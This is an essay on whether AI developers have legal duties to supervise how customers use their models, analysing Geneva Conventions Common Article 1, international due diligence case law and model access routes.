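# Must AI developers supervise how their customers use their models? Due diligence and downstream misuse

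## What supervision by a developer would involve

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models and supply them to other organisations, which build the models into products or use them in their own work. Some of these customers may use a model to break the law and harm people. Does the developer have a legal duty to supervise its customers, and to act when one of them misuses the model? Four bodies of law are the main possible sources of such a duty: states' treaty obligation to "ensure respect" for the laws of war, the international law of due diligence (a duty to take reasonable care without guaranteeing the result), export controls, and product liability.

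The question is hard because the customer commits the misuse, but the developer may be able to foresee, detect or stop it. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers bear some moral responsibility for any use they could reasonably have foreseen, whatever they intended, and that military use of civilian AI is plainly foreseeable. They consider the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer for what people do with hammers. They reply that everyone in the industry knows how widely AI applies, so its use in conflict should surprise no developer.

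The hammer comparison is stronger than they allow. A developer can know that an army somewhere will use its model and still not know which customer to watch. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) that general-purpose models end up in systems their developers never considered, which makes misuse difficult to anticipate. Even a convincing moral responsibility does not by itself create a legal duty. Developers sometimes act without a legal duty, as when Anthropic, by its own account, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

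### Who does what

A developer trains a model and supplies it to others. An integrator builds someone else's model into its own product. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations, and an end user is the person who types the requests. In the EU AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the developer is a "provider", the integrator is a "downstream provider", and "deployer" excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

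One firm can hold several of these roles. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that OpenAI trains the GPT models and also runs a store for applications built on them. They also report that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, which gives a sense of how many customers a supervisor would face.

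Misuse by a deployer differs from misuse by an individual chatbot user because the deployer runs the product, keeps its records and has every reason to hide what it is doing. When an individual uses a chatbot to help with a fraud, the developer and the deployer usually both want to stop it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) distinguishes a hostile user, who might spread requests over many fake accounts, from a hostile deployer, which might lie about which model it is running. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable deployer backed by a state. A developer's success in blocking individual fraudsters is therefore poor evidence that it could supervise an army using its model.

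"Downstream misuse" here means that a deployer, or someone the deployer serves, uses a supplied model in a way that breaks the law or the supply terms and harms others. Official definitions differ. The AI Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. The U.S. AI Safety Institute counts only the deliberate use of a model to cause harm.

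### Four access routes

How much a developer can do depends heavily on how the deployer gets the model.

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the developer's own servers, and the deployer's software sends it requests over the internet and receives answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes degrees of such access, from a fixed application, to an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), to an API that also allows fine-tuning (further training for the customer's needs). According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer hosting its own model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update safeguards and revoke access.

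Many deployers instead rent the model through another company's cloud. On Amazon's Bedrock service, developers cannot access the accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. They can still require supervision as a condition of use, but Amazon carries it out. Under the rules in AWS's *Data retention*, customers who want Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its two successors must ordinarily let Amazon keep their requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days and review them. Anthropic does not receive the content. Some customers can obtain an exemption, and most models on the service require no human review.

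An isolated installation runs on a network that the customer controls and outsiders cannot reach, such as a classified military network. In April 2026 Anthropic told a US appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of control, because the filing aimed to rebut the government's claim that it was a supply chain risk, a label meant to guard against sabotage, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Classified work can also be done through the cloud. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which OpenAI runs its own safety software and keeps staff with security clearances involved. OpenAI expects this to let it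 verify independently that the military respects its limits, but it made that prediction while defending a new and disputed contract.

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download and run. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* emphasises that the developer loses all of the host's controls over a downloaded copy. Other people can remove the copy's safeguards or pass it on without the developer knowing. The developer is left mostly with the licence and its earlier decision whether to publish.

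### Six steps of supervision

"Supervision" covers several activities, which differ in cost and in how far they intrude on the customer:

- Screening customers: finding out who a customer is and what it wants the model for, before supplying it.
- Setting terms, usually through a usage policy, the part of the contract that forbids certain uses.
- Monitoring use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests cheap automated scans, with people checking what the scans flag.
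- Investigating a suspicion, which may mean putting questions to the deployer as well as reading records.
- Suspending access, for one account or for a whole organisation.
- Reporting to authorities. Trusilo and Danks think monitoring will achieve little unless governments set up a channel to receive such reports.

A legal duty may cover only some of these steps. A statute could require a developer to screen customers before signing a contract but impose no duties afterwards. A court could hold that a developer should have suspended a customer once it knew of a crime, without holding that it should have looked for one. A developer's options also depend on how customers get the model. A developer can attach terms to open weights, but it has no account to suspend, and Williams and colleagues judge that many of the duties lawmakers might place on developers are impractical for open models.

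Monitoring is probably the most disputed step. Williams and colleagues warn that a duty to monitor could push developers towards widespread surveillance, including storing chat logs for long periods. Trusilo and Danks dismiss the privacy objection as an attempt to avoid responsibility, since companies routinely make money from user data. That reply may work against an advertising business, but it is much weaker against a hospital or a law firm that pays for a service precisely because nobody else will read its documents.

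### The legal distinctions that matter

International law mostly places duties on states. A treaty does not by itself give a company a duty towards anyone, but it can reach companies indirectly. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described how in its advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). The treaty at issue bound only the states that had accepted it, and those states had to use their power over the mining companies they sponsored to make its rules apply to them through domestic law.

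The US guidelines on misuse are a voluntary draft, so a developer does not break the law by ignoring them. But voluntary guidance can gain legal weight later, as Williams and colleagues note, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care may consider what the government had recommended.

Lawyers also distinguish obligations of result, which require a specific outcome, from obligations of conduct, which a state can meet through proper effort even if the harm occurs. A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis* gives examples from climate treaties: states must adopt national policies, which is an obligation of result, and must do their best to cooperate on developing cleaner technology, which is an obligation of conduct. In the seabed opinion, ITLOS treated the duty "to ensure" that mining companies obey the rules as an obligation of conduct, and equated it with due diligence.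 A company's violation therefore did not automatically make the sponsoring state liable. The tribunal added that the standard rises with the risk of the activity and can change as knowledge improves. If a similar standard applied to AI, developers might have to take more care with more capable models.

Three forms of liability matter in claims against companies. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the injured person must show what a careful developer would have done differently. Under strict liability, a maker may have to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful, so the argument shifts to whether the product was defective. Secondary liability applies to someone who helped or enabled another person's wrong, and it commonly depends on what the helper knew. A developer that didn't know about a deployer's crimes might still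 face a negligence claim for failing to check. If it knew and kept supplying the model, it might face a claim for assisting. Either claim is hard to prove, because outsiders know far less than the developer about how the model works and who uses it.

### From a rule for states to a duty for developers

Arguments from international law for a duty to supervise depend on three claims: a rule binds a state, the state must therefore regulate companies, and the regulation must therefore require developers to supervise deployers.

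Any of these can fail. The rule may not cover the conduct at issue. Governments disagree, for example, about whether Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, the source of the words "ensure respect", obliges them to influence foreign armies. A state that must act may be free to use means other than regulating companies. In the deep-sea case the treaty called for laws and regulations, but many international rules are less specific. The International Court of Justice partly closed this gap in its July 2025 opinion on climate change, where it said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* quotes the passage.

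The argument looks weakest where it moves from government regulation to supervision by developers. A government can make AI developers test their models before release, or place duties on the firms that adapt the models, without requiring developers to watch their customers. The deep-sea opinion does not settle the matter either, because a mining company damages the seabed through its own operations, while an AI developer supplies a tool that someone else uses to do harm.

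Export controls and product liability avoid much of this difficulty because they belong largely to national law and already bind companies. Anyone relying on them can therefore ask directly whether the law requires companies to supervise their customers.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in one country supplies a general-purpose model to an integrator in another. The integrator builds it into software for analysing intelligence and sells the software to a foreign army, which uses it to rank people for attack. Such a case is plausible. Trusilo and Danks describe a demonstration in which Palantir, a US defence contractor, used an adapted open model from the research group EleutherAI, combined with live battlefield data, to propose courses of action. They found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict.

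Ranking targets is not itself unlawful under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. But suppose the army relies on the ranking and attacks people whom that law protects. The developer has no contract with the army and may not know that the army is the integrator's customer. The developer's usage policy may forbid targeting or not mention it. The integrator may be calling the model on the developer's servers, renting it through a cloud company, or running a copy on the army's own network. A journalist may already have written to the developer about the attacks.

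## The treaty duty to ensure respect for the laws of war

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians, and every state has joined them. Each opens with the same sentence, known as Common Article 1, in which these states promise "to respect and to ensure respect for the present Convention in all circumstances". "In all circumstances" comes from two treaties of 1929 and means a state is bound even when its enemy breaks the rules. "Ensure respect" was new in 1949, and lawyers still disagree about whose respect a state has to ensure.

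The first half of the promise, to "respect" the Conventions, requires a state to make sure that its army, ministries and agents follow them. If British forces run an AI system in a way that breaks the rules, Britain is in breach, even if a private company built the system.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, distinguish three readings of the duty to ensure respect. On the narrowest, a state is responsible only for its own organs and for people acting on its instructions or under its control. The middle reading adds everyone within its jurisdiction, including private companies. The widest adds other states at war, even in conflicts the first state has no part in. The British government takes the middle position, so Sari and Evans infer that it must ensure that AI developers within its jurisdiction respect the law of armed conflict.

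### The dispute over other countries' wars

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a driving force behind the Conventions, reads the duty most broadly. In October 2025 it published a new commentary on the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) describes five years of research and consultation behind the commentary. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary*, the ICRC divides a state's duty towards other warring parties in two. The negative duty is not to contribute to their violations, so a state has to assess the risk before it gives an army weapons, training or intelligence. The positive duty is to do everything reasonably within its power to prevent or end violations. How much a state must do depends on its knowledge, influence and capacity. It might protest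 through diplomats, condemn the violations publicly, suspend cooperation or stop selling arms.

The ICRC has held this view for some time. Dörmann and Serralvo, then members of its legal division, argued in *Common Article 1 to the Geneva Conventions* that states outside a conflict have a legal obligation to act. Robson (2020), a British government lawyer who disagrees, notes in *Ensuring Respect for the Geneva Conventions* that all three commentaries the ICRC had updated by then took the same view.

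The 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States supports the negative duty. The ICJ, the UN's principal court, found that the United States had encouraged the contras, a rebel force, to break humanitarian principles by giving them a manual on guerrilla warfare. It did not treat any resulting crimes as acts of the United States. A state can therefore be at fault for how it deals with a fighting force even when the force's crimes are not legally its own. But Schmitt and Watts (2020) point out in *Common Article 1 and the Duty to "Ensure Respect"* that the case was about active encouragement of rebels, and that the court did not decide whether states must take steps to make other states comply.

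Supporters of a positive duty rely more on the ICJ's 2004 advisory opinion about the wall that Israel built in occupied Palestinian territory, *Legal Consequences of the Construction of a Wall*. The court concluded, by 13 votes to 2 according to *Smoke, Mirrors and Killer Whales*, that all parties to the Fourth Convention had an obligation "to ensure compliance by Israel with international humanitarian law". The conclusion is clear, but advisory opinions do not bind states, and the court gave almost no reasons for it. Judge Kooijmans, who voted against it, objected that the court never explained where the duty came from. He could not see what a state was supposed to do beyond making diplomatic protests.

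Hill-Cawthorne (2023), in *Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions*, builds a better case from what states have done since 1949. For decades, large majorities in the UN General Assembly have voted for resolutions that invoke Common Article 1 to call on states to make Israel comply with the Fourth Convention. Few governments openly reject the wide reading. Hill-Cawthorne counts the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, and finds that all four have supported it at other times. Australia's position is harder to classify.

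Opposition to the broad reading has been inconsistent, as the American record shows. In April 2016 the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that the United States did not share the "expansive interpretation" of the article and would promote compliance by others as a matter of policy. But in the early 1970s, replying to an ICRC questionnaire, the United States had accepted "a duty to exercise their moral suasion and influence" on behalf of all parties to the Conventions. A Just Security contributor who drew attention to this reply had thought the ICRC's reading unsupportable, and admitted that the reply gave him pause. In 1990 the United States also voted for a Security Council resolution that called on states to ensure Israel's respect for the Fourth Convention.

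Critics answer that the states that negotiated the Geneva Conventions in 1949 never agreed to such a broad duty. Schmitt and Watts draw on the Dutch scholar Frits Kalshoven, who studied the negotiating records at length and concluded that states have a legal duty regarding their own forces and population, but only a moral one regarding other states. France, Norway and the United States objected to a broad meaning at the time. Some cite a 1952 ICRC commentary as early support for the broad reading. ILA Reporter paraphrases it as holding that other states "must" try to bring an offender back into line, but the words Schmitt and Watts quote from it are "may, and should", which sounds much more like encouragement than obligation.

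They also point out that most states stay silent about most violations, and that hardly anyone accuses them of breaking the law by doing so. In 2015, for example, the United States accused Russia of serious violations in Ukraine but still imported more than $16 billion of Russian goods. Hill-Cawthorne replies that governments have political reasons for not criticising one another's silence, so the lack of criticism reveals little about what they think the law is. That is fair, but the duty still has very little enforcement.

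The dispute is partly about when later practice can settle a treaty's meaning. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this if the practice establishes "the agreement of the parties". Schmitt and Watts think that open objections from a few states are enough to prevent agreement. Hill-Cawthorne argues that international courts are less strict, and gives the example of *Loizidou v Turkey*, in which the European Court of Human Rights relied on nearly universal practice to hold Turkey to an interpretation it had consistently rejected.

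The negative duty seems fairly well established, at least at its core. Even Schmitt and Watts accept that states may not encourage violations, though they derive the rule from other principles. The positive duty has broad support, but states don't agree on what it requires. The ICRC itself acknowledged in its 2020 commentary that states disagree about the duty's legal nature.

On the wide reading, a state that helps a foreign army must consider the risk of violations before helping and respond if they follow. If the critics of that reading are right, the state is responsible mainly under the general rules on aiding another state's wrong. Hill-Cawthorne considers those rules much more limited and likely to miss many common forms of military help, such as sharing intelligence. Schmitt and Watts would narrow the duty under Common Article 1 further, applying it almost entirely to states that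 are themselves at war. On their view, an AI developer's home state would owe almost nothing under the article if it were at peace.

### Why companies are not bound directly

Whichever reading is right, the duty belongs to governments. In *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL*, Zwanenburg (2024) points out that only "High Contracting Parties" undertake to ensure respect, and companies are not parties. Most writers also deny that companies have international legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law, although some treat them as full or partial subjects of it. Zwanenburg finds only one direct mention of companies in the humanitarian treaties, a ban on misusing the Red Cross emblem. The drafters evidently could address companies explicitly, which makes it harder to argue that Common Article 1 implicitly covers them.

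National law can apply some of these rules to companies. In Britain, the Geneva Conventions Act 1957 makes it a crime to commit, or help someone else commit, a grave breach of the Conventions anywhere in the world. Sari and Evans warn that people working for firms that supply AI to British forces could be criminally liable if they aid a disproportionate attack. The ban on helping gives staff a reason to be careful about customers, but it does not oblige the company to monitor them.

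A company can also act under a government's direction, and the government is then responsible for the company's conduct. Sari and Evans use the example of a firm that provides an AI platform and cloud services to the Ministry of Defence. To the extent that the ministry directs the firm's work, the ministry, as the customer, must supervise the firm and make sure that the work complies with the law of armed conflict.

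Zwanenburg thinks businesses have a moral obligation to do more. They could write respect for IHL into contracts, use their influence on warring parties, or leave. The Japanese company Itochu ended its cooperation with an Israeli firm closely linked to the military, citing the ICJ's interim orders against Israel. Zwanenburg also mentions allegations that private satellite companies provided images which Russia used to aim cruise missiles at unlawful targets. An AI developer is more like a satellite company than an arms dealer, because its product is information and it may have many harmless customers. But the UN and OECD guidelines that support Zwanenburg's case for positive action are not legally binding.

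### What governments might have to require

Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, argued in July 2026 that the treaty obliges states to regulate the developers of military AI. The argument does not depend on the wide reading, because it begins with companies on a state's own territory or under its jurisdiction. Long before the fighting, technology companies make many of the decisions that determine whether an army can use an AI system lawfully. On this argument, states must therefore take reasonable measures to keep these companies from contributing to violations.

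Roscini proposes four kinds of measure. States should pass laws that require developers to assess their designs against IHL and correct foreseeable faults, such as biased training data. Contracts for military AI should require suppliers to show that their systems have passed testing and legal review and "continue to be monitored after deployment". Developers should have to explain a system's capabilities and limits to its military users, so that operators do not trust it too readily. Before authorising an export, a government must assess whether there is a foreseeable risk that the recipient will use the technology to commit violations.

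Design assessments and export checks would not make a developer supervise its customers after delivery, because both happen before delivery and the government carries out the export checks. The duty to inform could continue after delivery, but it has the developer give information to the army, so the developer learns nothing about what the army is doing.

The contract term on monitoring comes closest to requiring supervision. Roscini does not specify who would do the monitoring or what they would look for. Since the term appears alongside testing and risk reduction, it most naturally means checking that the system still works as it should. An army could satisfy it by tracking error rates, without showing the developer its targets. The term would also apply only where a government had chosen to buy on those conditions, so it would not cover a foreign army that bought its software from an integrator.

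Sari and Evans think the treaty demands less of governments than Roscini does. Few rules of armed conflict concern the design of weapons rather than their use. Britain may develop and possess an AI system that it could not lawfully use, unless a specific treaty forbids it, so they conclude that Britain cannot be obliged to stop a company from doing the same. Roscini's design laws would then be sensible policy that no treaty requires. This objection is persuasive for general-purpose models, which a developer may have built with no military use in mind. It is weaker against Roscini's export checks, because by then the government can examine the conduct of an identifiable recipient.

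Even if Roscini is right, a government that relied on export licences and criminal law might do enough to comply.

### Monitoring the recipient

One proposal in legal scholarship on autonomous cyber capabilities (software agents that carry out tasks in computer networks without real-time human control) comes much closer to supervision. It would require a state that has supplied such software to another state to monitor how the recipient uses it, and to restrict or end further transfers and other support if the recipient breaks IHL. No state practice supporting the proposal has been publicly reported, so it is better evidence of what some lawyers think states should do than of what states accept.

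The duty does not pass automatically to a company. It applies to a state that has supplied the software, but a developer usually sells on its own account, and its government may only license the export. The duty also depends on the wide reading of Common Article 1, because the state would be monitoring another country's army. A government could monitor that army through its embassy, intelligence services or military advisers, without involving the developer.

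A government might still want the developer's help. If the army's software sends its requests to the developer's servers, the developer may be the only outsider able to see them. The government could then require the developer to keep records and report what it finds. The developer would have a legal duty to monitor, but that duty would come from the statute, licence or contract that imposed it, so a developer that had received no such instruction could not breach it.

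### Who reviews a new weapon

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Conventions with more than 170 parties, separately requires states to review new weapons. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries conduct these reviews. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires such reviews.

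The ICRC thinks Common Article 1 also requires weapons reviews. Buchan agrees, but he considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36, because it requires a state to review a weapon only before fielding it and only for compliance with IHL.

The state conducts the review, and Buchan expects its reviewers to consult the manufacturer when a private company built the system. Roscini adds that a single review is not enough for AI, because updates and retraining can change how a system behaves, so an army would have reason to want regular information from its supplier. But Sari and Evans note that Article 36 does not apply when a company develops a weapon independently of government.

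Software that only recommends targets may escape review. Sari and Evans argue that a system whose output only informs a commander's decision is neither a means nor a method of attack. Their argument concerns a different rule, and "warfare", the term in the review rule, is broader than "attack", but a government that wanted to avoid a review could use the same reasoning.

### Whether industry can do the job

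Bruun and Goussac, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, worry that governments will leave too much of this to companies. In a May 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, they questioned whether suppliers can make military AI "lawful by design". They found few references to IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Anthropic, Palantir and Lockheed Martin. A website is weak evidence of what a company's lawyers know. Bruun and Goussac also accept that firms might hire more IHL experts if governments asked them to.

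Bruun and Goussac's better argument is that no design can guarantee lawful use. A well-designed system can still contribute to a violation if an army uses it in the wrong conditions or its operators do not understand it. They conclude that the obligation must stay with states, which need their own means of checking what suppliers tell them, such as independent testing or contracts that require disclosure.

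Writing about design, Sari and Evans analyse an imaginary strike that kills too many civilians because an AI system gave the commander bad advice. Whether the commander broke the rule against disproportionate attacks depends on the harm he expected, given the information reasonably available to him, not on the harm that followed. Supervision faces a similar problem. A developer reading the requests sent to its model would rarely have the rest of the intelligence or know what military advantage the commander hoped to gain, so it would often be unable to tell a lawful strike from an unlawful one.

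Some supervision doesn't require that judgement. A developer can find out that an integrator has resold its model to an army that the contract excludes. It can also pass a credible report of attacks on civilians to its government, which is better placed to investigate. Bruun and Goussac's argument is a good reason not to make developers judge military operations, but a weaker reason to let them ignore the reports they receive.

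### The hypothetical case under Common Article 1

In the hypothetical case, the state whose army ranks people for attack has the clearest duty. Its commanders must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and on Sari and Evans's analysis they cannot trust the ranking without good grounds to think it reliable.

The integrator's government has jurisdiction over the company that sold the software to the army. On the middle reading, it must ensure that the integrator itself takes no part in violations, and it might use criminal law to do this. On the wide reading, it should also have considered the risk before authorising the sale, and must now use its influence with the army's government.

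The developer's government is further removed. The middle reading requires little of it unless the developer or its staff are knowingly assisting the attacks. On the wide reading, its duty grows with its knowledge, but the journalist's letter went to the developer, and the government may never have seen it. If the government does learn of the attacks, Common Article 1 lets it choose how to respond. It could protest to the army's state, put pressure on the integrator's government, or order the developer to cut the integrator off.

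The developer does not breach Common Article 1 by ignoring the letter, though its staff may risk criminal liability if they keep helping once they know about the attacks. An order from its government to cut off the integrator would change the developer's legal position but do little to stop an army that already runs its own copy of the model.

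## What international courts have required under due diligence

Governments disagree about what Common Article 1 requires of them when a foreign army breaks the law. Since at least 1872, courts and arbitrators have applied other rules to decide when a state must answer for harm that someone else commits, mostly using the standard of due diligence. The oldest of the leading cases is also the closest to the question about AI, because it concerned private companies that supplied a foreign navy.

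### The *Alabama* claims

During the American Civil War the Confederacy, the breakaway Southern states, bought ships in Britain to attack Northern merchant shipping. The most notorious, the *Alabama*, began as number 290 at the Laird yard in Birkenhead. In June 1862 Dudley, the US consul in Liverpool, warned that the ship was meant for the Confederates. He called the evidence "entirely conclusive to my mind" in a letter published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The ship got away that summer and took on its equipment from two other vessels near Terceira in the Azores. In October the Foreign Office conceded that people could evade the Foreign Enlistment Act, the statute against equipping foreign warships, but replied that the government could not go beyond the letter of the law. *English Neutrality*, a pamphlet attacking Britain's conduct, reprints the reply.

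In 1871 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to five arbitrators in Geneva and wrote the rules the arbitrators would apply. Under those rules, a neutral government had to use due diligence to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from equipping a ship that the government had reasonable ground to believe would make war on a friendly power. It had to use the same care to stop such a ship from leaving if the ship had been specially adapted for war there.

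The arbitrators held that a neutral must exercise due diligence "in exact proportion to the risks" that a failure to do so would create for the countries at war, according to the award as The London Gazette printed it in September 1872. Britain had ignored American warnings while the *Alabama* was under construction, and ordered the ship's detention too late for the order to be carried out. It later let the ship into colonial ports when it should have seized it. The weakness of Britain's own statutes did not excuse it. All five arbitrators, including the British one, Sir Alexander Cockburn, found against Britain over the *Alabama*. They voted four to one to order Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold for all the claims together.

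Another of the ships, the *Shenandoah*, is a better parallel for general-purpose AI. It left London as a merchant vessel, the *Sea King*, and the Confederates turned it into a warship near Madeira. The arbitrators unanimously held that Britain had done nothing wrong up to that point. But the *Shenandoah* later called at the British colonial port of Melbourne, where the Confederates secretly recruited men. Three of the five arbitrators found the authorities there negligent and held Britain responsible for everything the ship did after it left Melbourne. A government may therefore be blameless when a company sells an ordinary product that a foreign force converts to military use, and still be at fault if the force comes back for more help. An army that uses a model on the developer's servers needs the developer's continued service, as if the ship had to return to port every day.

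The precedent has limits. Britain accepted the rules for the arbitration but denied that they had been law when the ships sailed. Cockburn thought the treaty had created a new liability. He also distinguished ordinary trade from help given to defeat an enemy, and argued that private citizens of a neutral country could sell weapons to either side. On that view, the duty to stop warships was an exception to a general freedom to trade and does not necessarily extend to every product an army finds useful.

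### What a state must know and whom it can influence

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* in the *Corfu Channel* case addressed the problem of proving what a state knew. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. The explosions killed 45 sailors and wounded 42, according to the court's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court refused to assume that Albania knew about them merely because it controlled the waters. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since a state's exclusive control of its territory often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof.

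The court had plenty of such evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely and had fired on foreign ships. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast. The court's experts tested visibility with a blacked-out boat on a moonless night and could see and hear it from one of the lookout posts. The court concluded by 11 votes to 5 that Albania was responsible, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court based this partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

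In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's close watch over its waters helped persuade the International Court of Justice that it must have known about the mines laid there. A government that required AI developers to report suspicious customers would also find it harder to claim it didn't know about misuse, which gives governments a reason not to require such reports. Due diligence partly offsets this incentive because it also covers what a state should have known.

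The International Court of Justice extended the due diligence inquiry beyond a state's own territory in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court held that Serbia had violated its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide, though it did not find that Serbia had committed it or been complicit in it. The duty to prevent genocide depends on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit it, which varies with distance and with political, military and financial ties. Serbia had armed and financed the Bosnian Serb forces, so its capacity was considerable.

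A state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that a state breaches this duty only if genocide follows and the state has manifestly failed to take the measures within its power. A state can be in breach even if those measures would not have worked, but Serbia paid no compensation because nobody had shown that Serbian pressure would have prevented the massacre. The court also limited its reasoning to the Genocide Convention, so other kinds of misuse would need a separate legal basis.

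Complicity is harder to prove. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it. In the genocide case, the court drew on this rule and observed that complicity requires some positive help, whereas a state can fail to prevent genocide by doing nothing. A government doesn't assist a foreign army just because a private developer in its territory sells a model to that army. It might be assisting if it financed the sale or supplied the model itself.

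European human rights law has a narrower test, from *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998). A teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father, after police had received months of reports about the teacher's behaviour. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must take reasonable measures within its powers when the authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes. This duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the state. The court found no violation of the right to life, because the family could not point to a moment when the police should have known that the danger was real and immediate.

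A developer's customer list would rarely give a government that kind of knowledge, but a warning that an army was about to use a model against a named journalist could. Even then, the treaty protects only people within a state's jurisdiction, and the victims of a foreign army's attack are usually outside the jurisdiction of the developer's home state.

### Control over private companies

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult, but not that the operating mill had caused unlawful pollution. It held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, including through "the monitoring of activities undertaken by such operators". Where an industrial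 project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must have the project's environmental impact assessed beforehand and monitored for as long as the project runs. The court left the content of the assessment to national law.

This comes closer than the older cases to requiring supervision, but it is the state that supervises the mill, which is equivalent to a regulator supervising an AI developer.

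The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal took a similar approach to mining companies in its 2011 opinion. It said that a state sponsoring a company may need to set up a system for actively supervising it, and that a contract with the company is not enough by itself. An AI developer's home state would therefore have difficulty arguing that the developer's own usage policy fulfilled the state's duty. The chamber also accepted that some damage might go uncompensated if the company could not pay and the state had been diligent.

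The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion is more relevant to suppliers. The court listed producing fossil fuels and granting licences to explore for them, as well as burning them, among the conduct for which a state may be responsible. Oil and gas do most of their damage when a customer burns them, often in another country, so the court was willing to consider conduct at the start of the supply chain. It also applied a stringent standard because of the gravity of the threat, while allowing for differences in states' capabilities. The comparison with AI is imperfect because burning fuel always releases carbon dioxide, while most uses of a model harm nobody.

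### Applying the standard to a developer's home state

Antonio Coco and Talita Dias's *'Handle with Care'* (2024) is the most direct work on how these rulings apply to AI. It describes a "patchwork" of duties that all require states to behave diligently. Two of these duties apply generally. The *Corfu Channel* principle covers acts that violate another state's rights when the host state knows, or should know, that they come from its territory. The no-harm principle covers significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activity, and a risk of such harm can be enough to trigger it.

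They are lenient about what counts as knowledge. They argue that a state should expect harm when AI is used in situations it wasn't trained for, because it is well documented that AI may fail in them. In their example, a government lets companies based in its territory use facial recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software wasn't trained to recognise. The example works because the government knows what the companies are doing. But it is possible to know that models can fail, or that criminals use them, without knowing anything about a particular customer, and in *Corfu Channel* the court wanted evidence about particular mines.

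Any government can foresee that some deployers will misuse powerful models, and this supports general measures such as safety rules or assessments before release. But an order to cut off a named customer needs some reason to suspect that customer. The *Alabama* arbitrators blamed Britain for ignoring warnings about one ship, and they did not suggest that it should have inspected every vessel leaving Liverpool.

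More severe risks require more care. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm could be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. Even if they are right, their argument concerns the danger of the technology itself, so it gives a government more reason to control what developers build than to make them monitor customers, such as an insurer or a police force, that use an ordinary model.

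A state's capacity depends partly on its law. Coco and Dias accept that nobody has to do the impossible, but they insist that states acquire the minimum means to meet their duties. A government with no legal power to make a developer suspend a dangerous customer would be in much the same position as Britain in 1862, and the *Alabama* arbitrators did not accept inadequate legal powers as an excuse. Capacity also depends on how users get access to a model. Nobody can recall open weights, so any diligence over them has to come before publication.

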